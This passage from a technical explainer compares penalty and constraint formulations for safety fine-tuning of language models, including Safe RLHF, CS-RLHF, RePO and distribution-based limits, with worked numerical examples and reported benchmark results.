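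where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential factor. This factor can be very small but never zero, so no finite weight removes a response that the reference policy could give.

Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and β = 1. With λ = 1, the exponents are 4 for the refusal, 3 for the safe answer and −1 for the harmful one. Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 0.37, and dividing each by the total gives the shares in the third row below.

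| λ | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | 84% | 2.65 | 2.98 |
| 0.306 | 24% | 35% | 41% | 1.59 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 0.28 | −3.43 |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 0.0002% | 0.05 | −3.91 |

The second row solves the constrained problem with the KL penalty, so the optimal multiplier is now about 0.306. The harmful share is 41%, higher than the one in three without the KL penalty, because that penalty keeps some refusals in the policy, and their low costs allow more harmful answers within the limit on average cost. A rectified penalty with any weight above 0.306 gives this same solution. With a linear penalty, raising the weight further moves the solution to later rows, and at λ = 2 the harmful answer appears about once in 460,000 responses. That is close enough to zero for most purposes, but the policy also refuses 95%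 of the time.

The result also depends on the reference policy. Suppose that for some prompt, perhaps one written to get around its safety training, the reference policy gives the harmful answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. With λ = 1 and β = 1, the harmful share is 33% instead of 0.5%, because the same exponential factors multiply different starting probabilities.

The KL penalty ensures that the linear penalty has exactly one best policy at each weight, and at λ* that policy solves the constrained problem. Without the KL term, the safe and harmful answers tie at λ*, and the policy could end up anywhere between them.

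### The ceiling in Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ and its split KL penalty lead to a different optimum. Using the 2023 version of the formula, one can work out where training would end up if λ were held fixed. Leaving out the supervised loss and PPO's clipping, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

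As λ grows, the fraction (r − λc)/(1 + λ) approaches −c, so the factor applied to each response approaches a limit of exp(−2c/β). With the full KL penalty in both signals, as in the 2024 version, the limit is exp(−c/β).

Dividing the score by 1 + λ, but not the KL penalty, is equivalent to keeping the original score and using a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2. In that form, raising λ from 1 to 9 increases the weight on harm ninefold, but it also increases the pull towards the reference policy fivefold. After the division, the coefficient on cost is λ/(1 + λ), which is half its maximum at λ = 1 and 90% of it at λ = 9. Beyond that, a larger multiplier mostly works by shrinking the reward's coefficient.

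This ceiling matters mainly for borderline harm, where the cost model assigns similar costs to acceptable and unacceptable replies. Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1. For two responses whose costs differ by 8, like the refusal and the harmful answer, the odds of the harmful one relative to the other can then fall as low as exp(−160) times their value under the reference policy, so the ceiling has no practical effect. But for a just unsafe response with a cost of +0.1 and a just safe one with a cost of −0.1, the factor is exp(−4), or about 1.8%. Under the 2024 version it is exp(−2), or about 14%.

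The ceiling also makes some thresholds unattainable. If the limiting policy still has an average cost above τ, the multiplier will keep rising with less and less effect, even when a policy that meets the threshold exists. In the example with β = 1, the limiting policy has an average cost of −3.96, so this would happen only with a threshold below −3.96.

### The guarantee in Certifiable Safe RLHF

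Pandit and colleagues justify the fixed weight in their method, CS-RLHF, with a theorem. Suppose every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. Let π̂ be the best policy under the rectified penalty, and π* the best policy under the constraint. Then π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*, and the average cost of π̂ exceeds the threshold by at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε.

The first half is correct. The policy π* incurs no penalty, and π̂ scores at least as well as π* after its penalty is subtracted, so the reward of π̂ before the penalty can't be lower. Some of any extra reward may come from breaking the limit.

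The proof of the second half is by contradiction. If π̂ exceeded the threshold by more than ε, its penalty would be more than R_max, which would push its penalised score below zero. The proof then relies on π* having a score of at least zero, so that π̂ could not have been the best policy. This step holds only if the average reward of π* is not negative. The assumption that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max does not ensure this, and reward scores learned from comparisons can easily be negative.

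The theorem as stated fails in a small case. Suppose a refusal has reward −1 and cost 0, a harmful answer has reward +1 and cost 0.15, and the threshold is 0. Since R_max is 1, the theorem requires a weight of 10 to keep the violation within 0.1. At that weight, the harmful answer scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the refusal's −1. The best policy therefore always gives the harmful answer and exceeds the threshold by 0.15, more than the 0.1 allowed.

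The repair is simple. Because π̂ scores at least as well as π*, its penalty can't be larger than its advantage in reward, and two average rewards between −R_max and R_max differ by at most 2R_max. So

$$\mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[c]-\tau\big)\;\le\;2R_{\max}$$

and a weight of at least 2R_max/ε is enough. If rewards are never negative, the original R_max/ε is fine. What counts is the spread between the highest and lowest reward, since adding a constant to every score changes no policy. Training also includes a KL penalty, which the theorem leaves out. With that included, the right-hand side grows by β times the KL divergence of π* from the reference policy, so a constrained optimum far from the reference policy calls for a larger weight.

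Pandit and colleagues add that a Lagrangian approach, meaning a linear penalty with a multiplier, cannot have such a guarantee. That is true for the reward but not for the violation, where the bound of 2R_max/ε still holds for a linear penalty with the same fixed weight. The policy π* meets the limit, so its linear penalty is zero or negative, and π̂ must still do at least as well on the penalized objective. In the example, the optimal policy under a linear penalty with a weight of 1 always picks the refusal, which has a reward of 0, compared with 5/3 for the constrained optimum.

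The theorem's one advantage over the exact penalty result is that it does not require concavity. The proof only compares two policies from the same set, so the theorem holds for the set of policies that a given neural network can represent, provided training finds the best one. However, its conclusion is much weaker. In the example, where rewards run from 0 to 3, a weight of 1 guarantees only that the average cost exceeds the threshold by no more than 3, while the exact penalty result shows that the excess is zero.

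### The weight that CS-RLHF uses

Pandit and colleagues write that they use "a fixed moderate" weight in practice and that their algorithm does not use R_max. They chose the weight by trying several values and list it as 20. Their cost model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, so this weight can't be compared directly with weights in Safe RLHF, whose cost scores have no such bounds. They list the threshold as −0.4 or −0.5. An average probability can't be negative, so these values probably follow Safe RLHF's sign convention and represent limits of 0.4 and 0.5.

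Their settings also clip scores at 50. If rewards really ranged that widely, the theorem's formula would bound the violation at 50/20 = 2.5, and the corrected formula would bound it at 5. An average probability can exceed a threshold of 0.4 by at most 0.6, so neither bound would rule anything out. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.05 would take a weight of 1,000, or 2,000 with the correction. If rewards stayed between −1 and 1, a weight of 20 would keep the violation within 0.1. Whether the guarantee is useful for the trained model therefore depends on the actual spread of rewards.

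The exact penalty result may do better here. If refusals have a cost near 0 and we ignore the KL penalty, a threshold of 0.4 leaves 0.4 of slack, and the earlier ceiling on λ* is the spread of rewards divided by 0.4. For rewards between −4 and 4, that ceiling is 20, so a weight just above 20 would be exact and the best policy would stay within the limit. For the same rewards, the corrected CS-RLHF bound allows a violation of 0.4, or an average cost of up to 0.8.

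The theorem also rectifies the true average cost, while the training code rectifies the average over each small batch of responses. Suppose the policy in the example is already at the constrained optimum, with one response in three harmful, and training draws batches of four. About 41% of batches will contain two or more harmful responses, which puts their average cost above zero. The penalty is active in those batches even though the policy meets the limit, and it pushes the policy to be more cautious than the theorem describes. This errs on the safe side, but it makes the best policy for the training code depend on the batch size as well as the weight.

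### Computing the multiplier before training

The alternative to picking a large weight is to find λ* itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that with a KL penalty this can be done before any training. Their method rests on the formula for π_λ. Putting that policy back into the penalised objective gives the best value reachable with each multiplier, a quantity known as the dual function. With a cost limit in place of their safety score, it is

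$$D(\lambda)\;=\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda\,(c-\tau)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right]$$

The inner average is over responses from the reference policy, which already exists, so developers can sample from it, score the responses once, and evaluate D for as many values of λ as they like.

The optimal multiplier is the non-negative λ at which D is lowest. D is convex, so ordinary descent finds it. D's slope at λ is the limit τ minus the average cost of π_λ, so D falls while that policy is over the limit, rises once it is under, and is flat where the average cost equals the limit. Safe RLHF uses the same slope to adjust its multiplier, but estimates it by training the policy and sampling new responses, while the one-shot method reweights a fixed set of responses.

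In the example with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the dual function is

$$D(\lambda)=\ln\frac{e^{4\lambda}+e^{1+2\lambda}+e^{3-4\lambda}}{3}$$

The dual function equals 2.07 at λ = 0 and 3.22 at λ = 1. Its minimum is 1.56, at about λ = 0.306, the optimal multiplier from the table. The constrained optimum has an average reward of 1.59 and a KL divergence of 0.02 from the reference policy. Its objective value, the reward minus the KL penalty, is also 1.56. The two values agree because the duality gap is zero, which Huang and colleagues establish for any problem of this kind in which some policy keeps the harm cost strictly below the limit.

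The requirement that λ not be negative matters when the limit is loose. In the example, the best policy without any penalty has an average cost of 2.98. If the limit were 3.5, D would keep falling as λ dropped below 0, and a negative λ would reward the policy for being more harmful until its average cost rose to 3.5. Huang and colleagues criticise an earlier method for leaving out this requirement.

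Once λ* is known, developers train the language model once on the combined score r − λ*c, with no constraint and no further adjustment. Huang and colleagues do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reinforcement learning loop. They create synthetic pairs by sampling two responses to a prompt and picking a winner at random, with Bradley–Terry odds based on the combined scores. A second version of the method needs no scoring models. It trains one policy on helpfulness preferences alone and another on safety preferences alone, then uses how far each has moved from the reference policy in place of the scores.

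In theory, this answers two of Pandit and colleagues' objections to Lagrangian methods. The first is that the multiplier has to be tuned separately for each prompt. An average-cost limit is a single constraint, so one multiplier applies to all prompts. The second is that such methods meet the limit only on average over the policies produced during training, and that the parameters of large models can't be averaged. With a KL penalty, the unique best policy at λ* meets the limit by itself, so no averaging is needed.

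Huang and colleagues state their limit as a margin of improvement over the reference policy instead of an absolute threshold. The two are interchangeable if the reference policy's average cost is known. In the example that cost is −0.67, so a threshold of 0 is a margin of −0.67, which lets the new policy be less safe than the reference policy. The margin form needs no zero point on the cost scale. Adding any amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the margin the same, so a scorer trained only on comparisons is enough. But a fixed margin allows a higher average cost when the reference policy is worse to begin with.

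They tested the predictions on the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B that Dai and colleagues started from, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, computed λ* for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and trained a model with each multiplier. They found that the measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones, and described the constraints as nearly satisfied. This is a good sign for the theory, though they used the same cost model to set the target and measure the result.

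The estimate of λ* stabilized after about 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt it was too large, especially for strict margins. This is probably because a strict limit requires a policy that concentrates on responses the reference policy rarely gives. A small sample tends to miss the safest of these, so it overestimates the reweighted average cost, and the calculation returns a larger weight. If no sampled response is safe enough to meet the threshold, D keeps falling as λ grows and the calculation returns no finite multiplier, even when one exists.

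## Can the average cost stay under the limit while single responses do harm?

The average cost can stay under the limit while single responses do harm, because costs far below the limit offset costs above it. In the running example, the best policy under an average-cost limit of 0 gives the harmful answer one time in three, and the safe answers, at −2 each, bring the average back to 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two prompts whose responses cost −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit, but the second response is still unsafe.

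### Offsetting across prompts

Training averages cost over prompts as well as over responses. Suppose the prompt in the example makes up one in 20 training prompts, and the rest are ordinary questions that the policy answers at a cost of −2. If the policy gives the harmful answer to the dangerous prompt every time, the average cost is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 4 = −1.7. This is well below the limit, so the multiplier falls towards zero. The policy could answer every dangerous prompt harmfully and still meet the limit unless such prompts made up more than a third of the training set, whereas an attacker sends only dangerous prompts.

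When the limit does bind, a single multiplier applies to all prompts, which can push the policy to opposite extremes on different prompts. Suppose two equally common prompts both offer the three responses in the example, except that the harmful answer to the second has a reward of 5 instead of 3. With a threshold of 0, the best policy always refuses the first prompt and always gives the harmful answer to the second. The costs of −4 and +4 average to 0, and the average reward is 2.5, compared with 1 for giving the safe answer to both prompts. The policy is too cautious on one prompt and dangerous on the other, the pattern Peng and colleagues warn about.

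### What a margin on the threshold buys

Developers can lower the threshold to leave a margin for error. In the original example, a margin of 3 removed the harmful answer but turned half of the responses into refusals.

How much protection a margin gives depends on the lowest cost that any response can have. If no response costs less than c_min and every harmful one costs at least c_harm, then

$$\text{share of harmful responses}\;\le\;\frac{\tau-c_{\min}}{c_{\text{harm}}-c_{\min}}$$

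because a larger share would push the average over τ even if all the other responses had the lowest possible cost. In the example this gives 1/2 for a threshold of 0 and 1/8 for a threshold of −3. To guarantee a harmful share of at most 0.1%, the threshold would have to be −3.992, and the policy could then give the safe answer at most 0.4% of the time.

Safe RLHF's cost scores have no minimum, so keeping the average below the limit by some margin doesn't cap the share of harmful responses. Peng and colleagues scored the released first-round Safe RLHF model on a test set and found an average cost of −12.50, yet 9.4% of its responses scored above zero. In the method of Pandit and colleagues, costs are probabilities between 0 and 1, so a limit on the average does cap the share of high-cost responses. A limit of 0.4 allows up to 40% of responses to score 1, or up to 80% to score 0.5.

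The held-out test that Chittepu and colleagues proposed in 2025 has the same gap, since it bounds only the average cost, however confidently.

### Charging each response for its own excess

The alternative is to apply the rectified penalty to each response before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;c-\tau)\big]$$

Rectifying each response's cost before averaging reverses the order that Pandit and colleagues use. A response below the threshold then contributes zero, so it can't offset the cost of a response above the threshold.

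In the example with τ = 0, the refusal now scores 0, the safe answer 1 and the harmful answer 3 − 4μ. The safe answer therefore scores highest at any μ above 1/2, whereas a linear penalty would favour refusals at those weights.

With a KL penalty (β = 1) and equal reference probabilities, the two penalties give these policies:

| Penalty | Weight | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
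| Linear | 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Linear | 2 | 95% | 5% | 0.0002% |
| Rectified, per response | 1 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Rectified, per response | 2 | 26.8% | 73.0% | 0.18% |

At the same weight, the linear penalty leaves less harm than the rectified penalty because it also rewards refusals for their low cost. The rectified penalty needs a weight of about 1.75 to reduce the share of harmful responses to 0.5%, but at that weight the policy still gives the useful answer 73% of the time, compared with 27% under the linear penalty.

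Each further tenfold cut in the harmful share requires raising the penalty weight by about 0.58, which is ln(10)/4, where 4 is the harmful answer's cost. If that cost were only 0.1, each tenfold cut would require raising the weight by 23. A per-response penalty therefore suppresses responses that the cost model scores as very harmful much more strongly than those it scores as slightly harmful.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

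Peng and colleagues built a training method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), on this kind of penalty. They start from the per-response limit with a threshold of 0. Their theorem states that this problem is equivalent to

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,c)\big]$$

In the proof, if a policy gives any response with a cost above 0, its average excess is positive, so a large enough λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low. If no response has a cost above 0, the last term is zero for every λ. The outer maximisation therefore selects only policies with no violations.

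This argument requires λ to be unbounded. If λ is capped at 15, a policy with an average excess cost of 0.001 is penalized by only 0.015, which a small gain in reward could outweigh. Without a KL penalty, a finite weight can be enough, as 1/2 is in the example. For every violating response, the weight must exceed the response's reward advantage over the best safe response divided by its excess cost. A response with an excess cost of 0.01 and 2 more reward than the best safe one would need a weight above 200.

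With a KL penalty, no finite weight removes harmful responses completely, because the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that can be tiny but never zero. The same is true under the linear penalty.

Peng and colleagues argue that strong duality (a duality gap of zero) is "very likely to fail" for strict limits, because no policy can bring the average excess below zero. In the example, the gap closes only as λ goes to infinity. The best reachable value is 0.309 with λ = 1 and 0.216 with λ = 2, while the constrained optimum is 0.215.

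A real language model gives every string some probability, so if even one string has a cost above 0, training cannot reach the theorem's target.

The algorithm works with a capped version. In each step it does the following:

1. It samples responses and splits them into those with a cost of at most 0 and those above 0.
2. For the safe ones, it raises the probability of high-reward responses and ignores cost.
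3. For the unsafe ones, it uses the combined signal (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ).
4. It increases λ by a small multiple of the batch's average excess cost, up to a maximum.

The researchers split the batch because PPO uses the difference between a response's cost and its expected cost. An unsafe response can have a lower cost than expected on a prompt where the policy usually does worse, so rectifying the difference would remove the response's penalty.

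Unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, this λ never falls. For Alpaca-7B, with a learning rate of 0.1, an average excess of 1 per batch would raise λ from its minimum of 1 to its maximum of 15 in 140 updates, after which RePO trains with a fixed weight. Dividing by 1 + λ also keeps the coefficient on cost below 1, so even an unlimited λ would not give the unbounded penalty that the theorem requires.

### How RePO performed

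Peng and colleagues first tested whether safe responses offset the cost of unsafe ones during training. They picked prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF barely improved the model's safety on these prompts, and in the last training steps about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe. With RePO, only a few responses per batch were unsafe. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

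They then compared full training runs, starting from Alpaca-7B and from Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The second baseline, SACPO, uses DPO to train a model on helpfulness and safety preferences one after the other. The share of responses that the cost model rates safe is measured on the Safe RLHF test set, while the share that GPT-4o rates safe comes from a separate evaluation with mostly different hostile prompts.

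| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
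| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Alpaca-7B, 3.9% of RePO's responses were unsafe, compared with 9.4% for Safe RLHF, and RePO earned a higher reward. The higher reward fits the example, in which a per-response penalty removes the policy's incentive to refuse. The GPT-4o results matter more, because the cost model used in the evaluation is the one RePO trained against. GPT-4o still judged 28% of the responses from the better RePO model unsafe.

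RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than rectification, although Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of rectification alone. The Alpaca-7B baseline is a model that Dai and colleagues trained with their own settings and released. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF. RePO also scaled the reward signal down to a tenth of the cost signal on Alpaca-7B and a twentieth on Llama3.2-3B, which strengthens the penalty at any given λ.

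### Comparing whole cost distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replace the average with a comparison between the full cost distributions of a new policy and a reference policy. For each policy, Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed, so 90% of responses have a cost of at most Q(0.9). The new policy is stochastically safer if its Q(q) is no higher than the reference policy's at every q. This is a strong condition because the new policy must be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given level of cost.

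The constraint in their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), is looser:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

This constraint adds up the improvements over the reference policy and requires the total to reach κ. Where the new policy is worse than the reference, the gap counts as zero. An average-cost limit that required the same improvement κ would subtract those losses, so every policy that meets the average limit also meets this constraint, but some policies meet only this constraint.

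In the example, suppose the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, κ is 0.5, and there is no KL penalty. The best policy under the RAD constraint gives the harmful answer 25% of the time and the safe answer otherwise. Its average cost is −0.5, which is higher than the reference policy's −0.67. If the limit instead required the average cost to fall by 0.5, the best policy would give the harmful answer 14% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds fully only when the new policy is nowhere worse than the reference, and they expect such losses to shrink towards zero during training.

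RAD becomes a limit on the tail when some positions count more than others. Chittepu and colleagues multiply the gap at each q by a weight and show that different weights correspond to different standard risk measures, including conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes. If only the worst tenth counts and κ is 5, the best policy in the example gives the harmful answer 1.7% of the time and the safe answer otherwise. No policy that meets this constraint can give the harmful answer more than 3.75% of the time, and a policy could reach that share only by refusing in all other cases.

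To train with this constraint, they need to know how it changes with the policy. They calculate this with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the lowest total transport cost. The sum of the gaps equals the lowest transport cost of moving the policy's harm costs onto the reference policy's, if only upward moves count. In each step they sample responses, score them and compute a set of quantiles for each policy. They then solve a smoothed version of the transport problem with Sinkhorn iterations, which repeatedly rescale the rows and columns of a table of moves until its totals match both distributions. They use the solution to estimate how much lowering each quantile would help, and they credit each response for every quantile that it falls at or below. A multiplier rises while the total improvement is below κ.

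They trained Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B with seven different weightings and three random seeds. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a threshold of −10, since the reference policy's average cost was about 0. By the cost model's scores, 55% of responses were safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF, so about 7% were still unsafe even with a margin of 10.

The CVaR weighting, which counts only the worst tenth of responses, reached 97% safe responses. The unweighted version reached 92%, slightly below Safe RLHF, as expected from a looser constraint. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model but a much lower cost in its worst tenth, so the two limits produce different policies. It also scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF.

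On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9% and equal on the rest. The win rate varied by about 8 points between seeds, so this is close to a tie. A model trained with weights that rise exponentially towards the worst responses did better, winning on 28.0% of prompts and losing on 19.9%. The comparison with Safe RLHF also doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because RAD used a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than Safe RLHF's PPO.

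### Limits on the worst responses and on the failure rate

Researchers have also changed the training objective. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to raise its average score over the worst share of its responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, extend this so that users can choose the share at generation time. These methods set no threshold, so they raise the scores of the worst responses without guaranteeing any particular level. They also average over the worst share separately for each prompt and then average across prompts, so high scores on one prompt can still offset low scores on another.

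Liu and colleagues tested the approach on a harm-reduction task, mainly with a 70-million-parameter model. They trained one policy on the worst 90% of its responses, which is close to training on the plain average, and another on the worst 10%. Over the worst 20% of responses, the first policy had an average cost of −5.57 and the second had −8.48, where lower is better. The second policy also did better over the worst 80%, at −9.14 compared with −8.74, so focusing on the worst responses did not make the broader average worse. The task measured only harm, so the results don't show whether helpfulness fell.

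A probability limit restricts how often violations occur. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses such a limit to keep a safe model safe while it learns a new task from data that may contain harmful examples. Each of 5,000 prompts has an approved answer, and the model's loss on that answer rises as the answer becomes less likely. The loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts.

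They also prove that a limit on the average doesn't prevent large rises on individual prompts, even when no score is negative, so none can offset another. For example, the average can rise by 0.01 while the scores on 9% of prompts rise by more than 0.1.

A count of violations has no useful slope for training, so they replace it with a ramp that is at least 1 for every violation. With Δ as the rise in loss and the settings they used, the ramp is

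$$\max\big(0,\;1+10(\Delta-0.1)\big)=\max(0,\;10\Delta)$$

Limiting its average to 0.05 is the same as limiting the average of max(0, Δ) to 0.005. In practice, the probability limit constrains a rectified average over examples, as RePO's penalty does, but it allows a small positive average where RePO allows zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their limit on harm by mixing harmful examples into half of the fine-tuning data. When the task was sentiment classification, the rate of harmful responses from Qwen-3.5-4B was 35.0% before fine-tuning, 54.6% after plain fine-tuning and 34.0% after fine-tuning with the limit. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 78.6%, 91.0% and 77.6%. The limit kept each model about as harmful as it had been at the start, which for Llama was very harmful. It also slowed learning on a harder task, school mathematics problems, where Qwen-3.5-4B reached 26.7%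 accuracy, compared with 63.3% after unrestricted fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab note that their limit covers a fixed set of written answers, so it does not directly restrict what the model generates.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar probability limit to made-up facts while the model generates text.

For the example with no KL penalty, the best policies under these different limits are:

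| Limit | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1.67 |
| Average cost at most −3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth at most 0 | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 1.07 |
| At most 5% of responses above 0 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 1.10 |
| Every response at most 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Within the worst tenth, safe answers at −2 can still offset harmful ones at +4, but this affects only a tenth of the responses. The 5% limit permits about as much harm in this example, but it does not account for severity. If the harmful answer cost 40 instead of 4, the same policy would still meet the 5% limit, while the limit on the worst tenth would lower the allowed harmful share to about 0.5%.

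### Is a per-response limit too brittle?

Average-cost limits remain the usual choice. In August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* called the average version the standard constrained objective. Pandit and colleagues defend average-cost limits, arguing that a worst-case limit on every response would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Yet the same paper criticises multiplier methods for satisfying the limit only on average, and calls per-instance guarantees essential against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training.

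Their argument is right about penalising the single worst response. Since a language model gives every string some probability, the highest cost among all possible responses is the same for every policy, so penalising it would not guide training. Penalising the worst response in each batch would guide training, but the guidance would depend on a single sample. Chittepu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they put nearly all the weight near one quantile instead of spreading it over the whole tail, as CVaR does. The version weighted near one quantile averaged 88% safe responses with a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, while the CVaR version averaged 97% with a standard deviation of at most 1 point.

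RePO avoids this problem by averaging the excess cost over all unsafe responses in a batch, so each one adds to the penalty and none determines it alone. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* points out that every possible response would have to comply, which is an obstacle to satisfying the limit exactly, but RePO's results suggest that training can bring a model much closer to satisfying it.

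Constraining the average cost has an advantage when harmful responses are rare. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe, 88% of batches of 128 contain no unsafe response, and a rectified penalty then has no effect on the update. A linear penalty uses the cost of every response, so each batch still provides information about which responses are safer. Developers who use a rectified penalty can compensate by training on more prompts that draw unsafe responses, as Dai and colleagues did when they added successful red-teaming prompts in later rounds.

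## What happens when the cost model misjudges harm?

The average-cost limit, the limit on the worst tenth and the per-response limit all apply to the scores that a cost model assigns. If the cost model misjudges a response, training enforces the limit on the wrong number. Training also estimates the average cost from a small batch of responses, which adds sampling error. Larger samples reduce the sampling error but don't correct the scores, and a larger penalty weight fixes neither problem.

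### Wrong scores and noisy averages

If the cost model gives the harmful answer in the running example a score of −1 instead of +4, all three responses score below the threshold of 0, so a rectified penalty is zero for every policy at any weight. This is true whether training rectifies the average cost or each response's cost. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the best policy gives the harmful answer 84% of the time, the same as with no penalty.

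A linear penalty still has some effect, because the refusal's score of −4 is lower than −1. With the weight fixed at 2, the harmful share falls to 4.5%, but the policy refuses 91% of the time. Safe RLHF wouldn't keep the weight at 2, because no mixture of these responses has an average cost above 0. The multiplier would fall towards zero, and the harmful answer would come back.

A margin also protects less when the cost model misjudges harm. With correct scores and no KL penalty, a threshold of −3 removed the harmful answer. When the cost model wrongly scores that answer −1, the best policy under the same threshold gives it one time in three and refuses otherwise.

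Sampling error is much easier to deal with than a wrong score. The policy that solves the original example gives one harmful answer at +4 for every two safe answers at −2, so its average cost is 0, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The average over a batch of 128 responses typically misses the true value by about 0.25, and the average over 4,000 misses it by about 0.04. Safe RLHF smooths its estimate with a moving average over recent batches. Smoothing doesn't correct a wrong score. If the cost model scores the harmful answer −1 instead of +4, a policy that always gives that answer has a measured cost of exactly −1 in every batch, and the estimate is always off by 5.

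### How accurate were Safe RLHF's cost models?

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on labelled data. They also trained a unified model on data from all three rounds to compare policies, but did not use it to train them.

| Cost model | Picks the more harmful response of a pair | Matches the safe/unsafe label |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
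| Unified | 70.4% | 85.8% |

The ranking accuracy looks poor partly because errors in the labels limit how high it can go. Annotators agreed with one another on safety 66.5% of the time, a figure that probably refers to rankings, since the paper compares it with agreement on a single overall preference. If annotators all have the same chance of ranking correctly, independently of one another, that chance must be about 79% to produce 66.5% agreement. A perfect cost model would then match the labels about 79% of the time, and the three models come within 5 points of that.

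The drop in safe/unsafe accuracy after round 1 is more worrying. The first round's data came from Alpaca-7B, which often gave plainly harmful answers. Later data came from policies that already gave fewer of them, and from prompts researchers had written to make those policies fail. The remaining harmful responses were probably harder to recognise, and a safety limit depends on the cost model recognising them.

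Accuracy also does not distinguish between unsafe responses marked safe and safe responses marked unsafe. If one response in ten were unsafe, a cost model that marked every response safe would be right 90% of the time. The labelled responses came from the policy before that round of reinforcement learning, so the accuracy figures do not cover the responses it learned to give during the round.

### Can ranking push a safe response above zero?

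Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model has a built-in bias against safe responses. Its loss combines rankings with safe/unsafe labels, and when a safe response is ranked below an even safer one, the ranking raises the cost assigned to the first response. K responses to a prompt form K(K − 1)/2 pairs but have only K labels, so they argue that the rankings outweigh the labels as K grows.

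Their worked case has a very safe response with its cost fixed at −0.9 and a second safe response, slightly more harmful, with an unknown cost C. With N rankings between them and K labels, the terms of the loss that involve C are

$$-N\log\sigma(C+0.9)\;-\;K\log\sigma(-C)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\sigma(C)\,\big(1+e^{C+0.9}\big)=\frac{N}{K}=\frac{K-1}{2}$$

At C = 0.1, the left side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 1.95, and with five responses (K = 5) the right side is 2. The safe response therefore gets a cost slightly above zero, which counts as unsafe.

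However, the case counts the labels differently from Safe RLHF. The loss that Dai and colleagues use adds the safe/unsafe terms for both responses to every pair, so a response that appears in N pairs has its label counted N times. Replacing K with N in the second term turns the equation into

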